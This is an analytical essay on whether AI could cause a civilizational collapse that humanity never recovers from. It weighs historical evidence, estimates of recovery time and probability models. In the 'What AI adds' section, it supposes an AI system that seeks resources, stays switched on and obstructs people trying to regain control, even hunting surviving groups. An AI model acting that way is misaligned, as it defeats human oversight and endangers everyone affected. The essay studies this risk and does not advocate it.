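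He thinks the risk is probably not critical yet. His examples, such as carmakers running short of some colours, fit that view because nobody starved. His long-run claim is also weaker than it sounds, because any constant risk becomes a near certainty over enough time. A 0.1 percent chance per year makes collapse 99 percent likely within 5,000 years. An argument about AI in this century depends on how fast the risk is rising, and the hypothesis gives no rate.

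### Could survivors rebuild?

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is more optimistic. In a passage quoted in Schliesser's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), MacAskill thinks warming of seven to ten degrees would do enormous harm in the tropics but finds it hard to see how it could lead directly to civilizational collapse. He also considers a catastrophe that kills 99 percent of humanity. According to A Happier World's summary, the 80 million survivors, about as many people as lived in 2500 BC, would have tools, buildings, books and some of today's engineers and farmers, so they would probably industrialize again, though it might take centuries. The main worry is that they might not find enough coal close to the surface.

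Rodriguez looked separately at whether survivors would die out and whether they would rebuild. In her 2020 analysis, she judges extinction within a generation exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity dies and the infrastructure survives, which is close to what happened in the regions worst hit by the Black Death. She considers extinction still very unlikely after a nuclear winter that leaves 800 million people. She thinks it becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

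Her main argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups, all of which would have to fail. Suppose 8 million people survive and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out.

| People per group | Number of groups | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

Rodriguez finds it implausible that a group of 100,000 or more would be as likely to disappear as the last two rows indicate. She also estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, who know how to grow food without modern industry. But she also cites the Franklin expedition, whose well-equipped crew died for lack of local knowledge in the Arctic, where the Inuit lived comfortably.

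The calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others', as Rodriguez acknowledges. If a single cause, such as a disease or a very long winter, has a 5 percent chance of wiping out every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5 percent no matter how many groups there are.

Her estimates of rebuilding are less secure. Farming began separately in several regions after the last ice age, so she expects that people would invent it again in a suitable climate. The industrial revolution happened only once. Song China and the Roman Empire may have come close to one, but scholars disagree about whether either could have gone further. In her best case, starting from hunting and gathering, recovery takes 100 to 3,700 years, and in her pessimistic case 1,000 to 33,000. She puts the chance of eventual recovery at between 97 and 99.99 percent.

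That high figure comes largely from the method. She takes the yearly risk of natural extinction to be 1 in 870,000 and calculates the chance that humanity survives long enough to recover. That chance is about 96 percent over 33,000 years, close to the bottom of her range, and 75 percent over 250,000 years, roughly how long our species took to industrialize the first time. The calculation leaves out the outcome she set out to assess, in which people survive but never industrialize. When she posted the draft, she warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong and that she had come to think stagnation somewhat more likely. Her biggest reason was that extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

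MacAskill and Rodriguez can both be right about warming, because he discusses whether it would cause a collapse and she discusses whether it would prevent a recovery. But their optimism is not independent, because MacAskill advised her on the project.

Jehn (2024) used the historical record to estimate how long each stage of recovery would take. He allows about 2,000 years from foraging to established farming, 2,500 from there to a complex pre-industrial society and 500 to industrialize, for a total of 5,000 years and a range of 3,400 to 8,500. These figures assume good conditions. The middle stage has the best evidence, because complex societies arose independently in several parts of the world. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80 to 25 percent in 50 years, but it borrowed technology from countries that had already industrialized. Jehn thinks a return to pre-industrial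 life is likely if the planet is still in good shape, and considers anything beyond that quite uncertain.

Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery for the essay collection *How Worlds Collapse*, said in a comment on A Happier World's script that he thinks extinction after a collapse and an unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely, though he does not rule them out. He is more concerned about the values and political systems of whoever rebuilds. A society could regain electricity and factories under a permanent tyranny, which Ord would call an unrecoverable dystopia. An estimate of technological recovery alone would count this as a success.

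### How the present differs from the past

Several differences make historical comparisons less reliable, and each could make a modern collapse either worse or milder.

| Difference | Why a collapse could be worse | Why it could be milder |
|---|---|---|
| Global supply chains | A failure in one country can stop production in others | Unaffected regions can send food and spare parts |
| Few farmers in rich countries | Most people there could not feed themselves | A billion or more people elsewhere still live by subsistence farming |
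| Nuclear weapons | A war could destroy many states at once and ruin harvests | Fear of them may have prevented wars between great powers |
| Wealth and knowledge | Much of the knowledge belongs to specialists who depend on each other | Societies have larger reserves, better medicine and many copies of useful books |
| No independent society outside the system | Nobody could help or take over after a global collapse | Few states have a conqueror waiting for them to weaken |

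People disagree about the net effect of these differences. Rodriguez reports that some researchers, including Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding civilization, think civilization would probably collapse if half the population or less died. Most of the experts she spoke with thought it extremely unlikely that all critical systems would fail everywhere, and she agrees. She thinks four billion survivors would keep power and water running in at least some places.

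The links between countries matter more for the risk of global collapse than the fragility of any one country. Suppose ten major states each have a 5 percent chance of collapse in a decade, about the historical rate at which states ended for any reason. If the collapses are independent, the chance that all ten happen in the same decade is about 1 in 10 trillion. If the states always collapse together, it is 1 in 20. Historical termination rates for single states are therefore compatible with a very wide range of risks of global collapse. To narrow the range, researchers would have to study how failures spread between countries today.

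### What AI adds

AI could strengthen those links. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if essential institutions rely on the same models, infrastructure or decision systems, they may fail together. A drought in Anatolia did not stop the Nile from flooding, but one flaw in an AI model used by hospitals, banks and power companies in fifty countries could affect them all at once, including those in rich, well-governed countries.

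Speed is another difference. The Black Death took several years to cross Europe, and a state in decline often had decades to try reforms. Software can act across the world within seconds. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI can do and people's ability to evaluate, monitor and interrupt it. They admit that neither has an agreed measure, and that people may keep enough control even if the gap grows. Historians could usefully measure how long past governments needed to notice a crisis and respond, because a method that took ten years to work would not help with a failure that takes a day.

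Automated services could also make recovery harder. Manheim describes farms that might be unable to run their irrigation or feed their cows if remote servers went down. Workers can switch back to manual methods at first, but after twenty years the people who knew those methods may have retired. The same outage would then cause a longer crisis, even if the AI system were just as reliable. This resembles the erosion claim, with lost skills in place of repeated shocks. Organizations could test for it by switching off an automated service for a day each year and recording whether people still manage without it.

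The biggest difference from the past would be a threat with goals of its own. Droughts and plagues do not try to prevent recovery, but Sienicki and Sienicki explain that an AI system might, even if it hated no one. Depending on its goal and surroundings, it might gain from having more resources or staying switched on, and people trying to regain control would interfere with that. Sienicki and Sienicki do not think that every capable system must behave this way.

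If one did, Rodriguez's argument about separate groups of survivors would be much weaker, because the system could look for the groups that were doing well. The closest historical parallels would be conquests and slave raids, such as those on Rapa Nui. Conquered peoples have often survived, but many never regained control of their land. Even these parallels are imperfect, since the conquerors were human and human society continued.

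### From collapse to existential catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three final outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. A global collapse leads to one of these only if humanity never recovers, so the route through collapse has two factors:

P(existential catastrophe through collapse) = P(global collapse) × P(no recovery, given global collapse)

If the first probability is 10 percent and the second is 5 percent, the result is 0.5 percent. Raising the second to 50 percent raises the result to 5 percent, even though collapse is no more likely. A writer who shows only that AI could cause a collapse has therefore left out a factor that can change the result tenfold.

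History is mainly useful for estimating the first factor. It shows how often states withstand shocks of various sizes, but not how likely AI is to cause a shock or how far the damage would spread. The second factor has no historical cases, and regional recoveries are weak substitutes. Better evidence is that people in separate places invented farming and the state without outside help, but this shows only that humanity could return to a pre-industrial level.

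A perfect record of regional recovery would also not rule out a small risk of permanent collapse. If 3 percent of collapses were permanent, thirty in a row would still end in recovery about 40 percent of the time.

The two factors are not independent, either. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that the same institutions and infrastructure may be needed both to prevent a catastrophe and to recover from one. The cause of the collapse also matters, as in this example with invented numbers.

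| Cause of collapse | Chance of collapse | Chance of no recovery | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared systems fail, then the danger passes | 8% | 2% | 0.16% |
| An AI system goes on obstructing recovery | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |
| Either | 10% | 13.6% | 1.36% |

Applying the 2 percent from past disasters to every kind of collapse would give a total of 0.2 percent, about a seventh of the true figure in this example. Nearly all of the danger comes from the rarer cause, for which there is the least historical evidence. If the kind of collapse in the second row were impossible, the historical figure would be about right. Settling the disagreement therefore requires evidence about what AI systems will be able and inclined to do.

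An estimate of the total risk also has to include the two routes that don't go through collapse: direct extinction and the gradual handover of authority.
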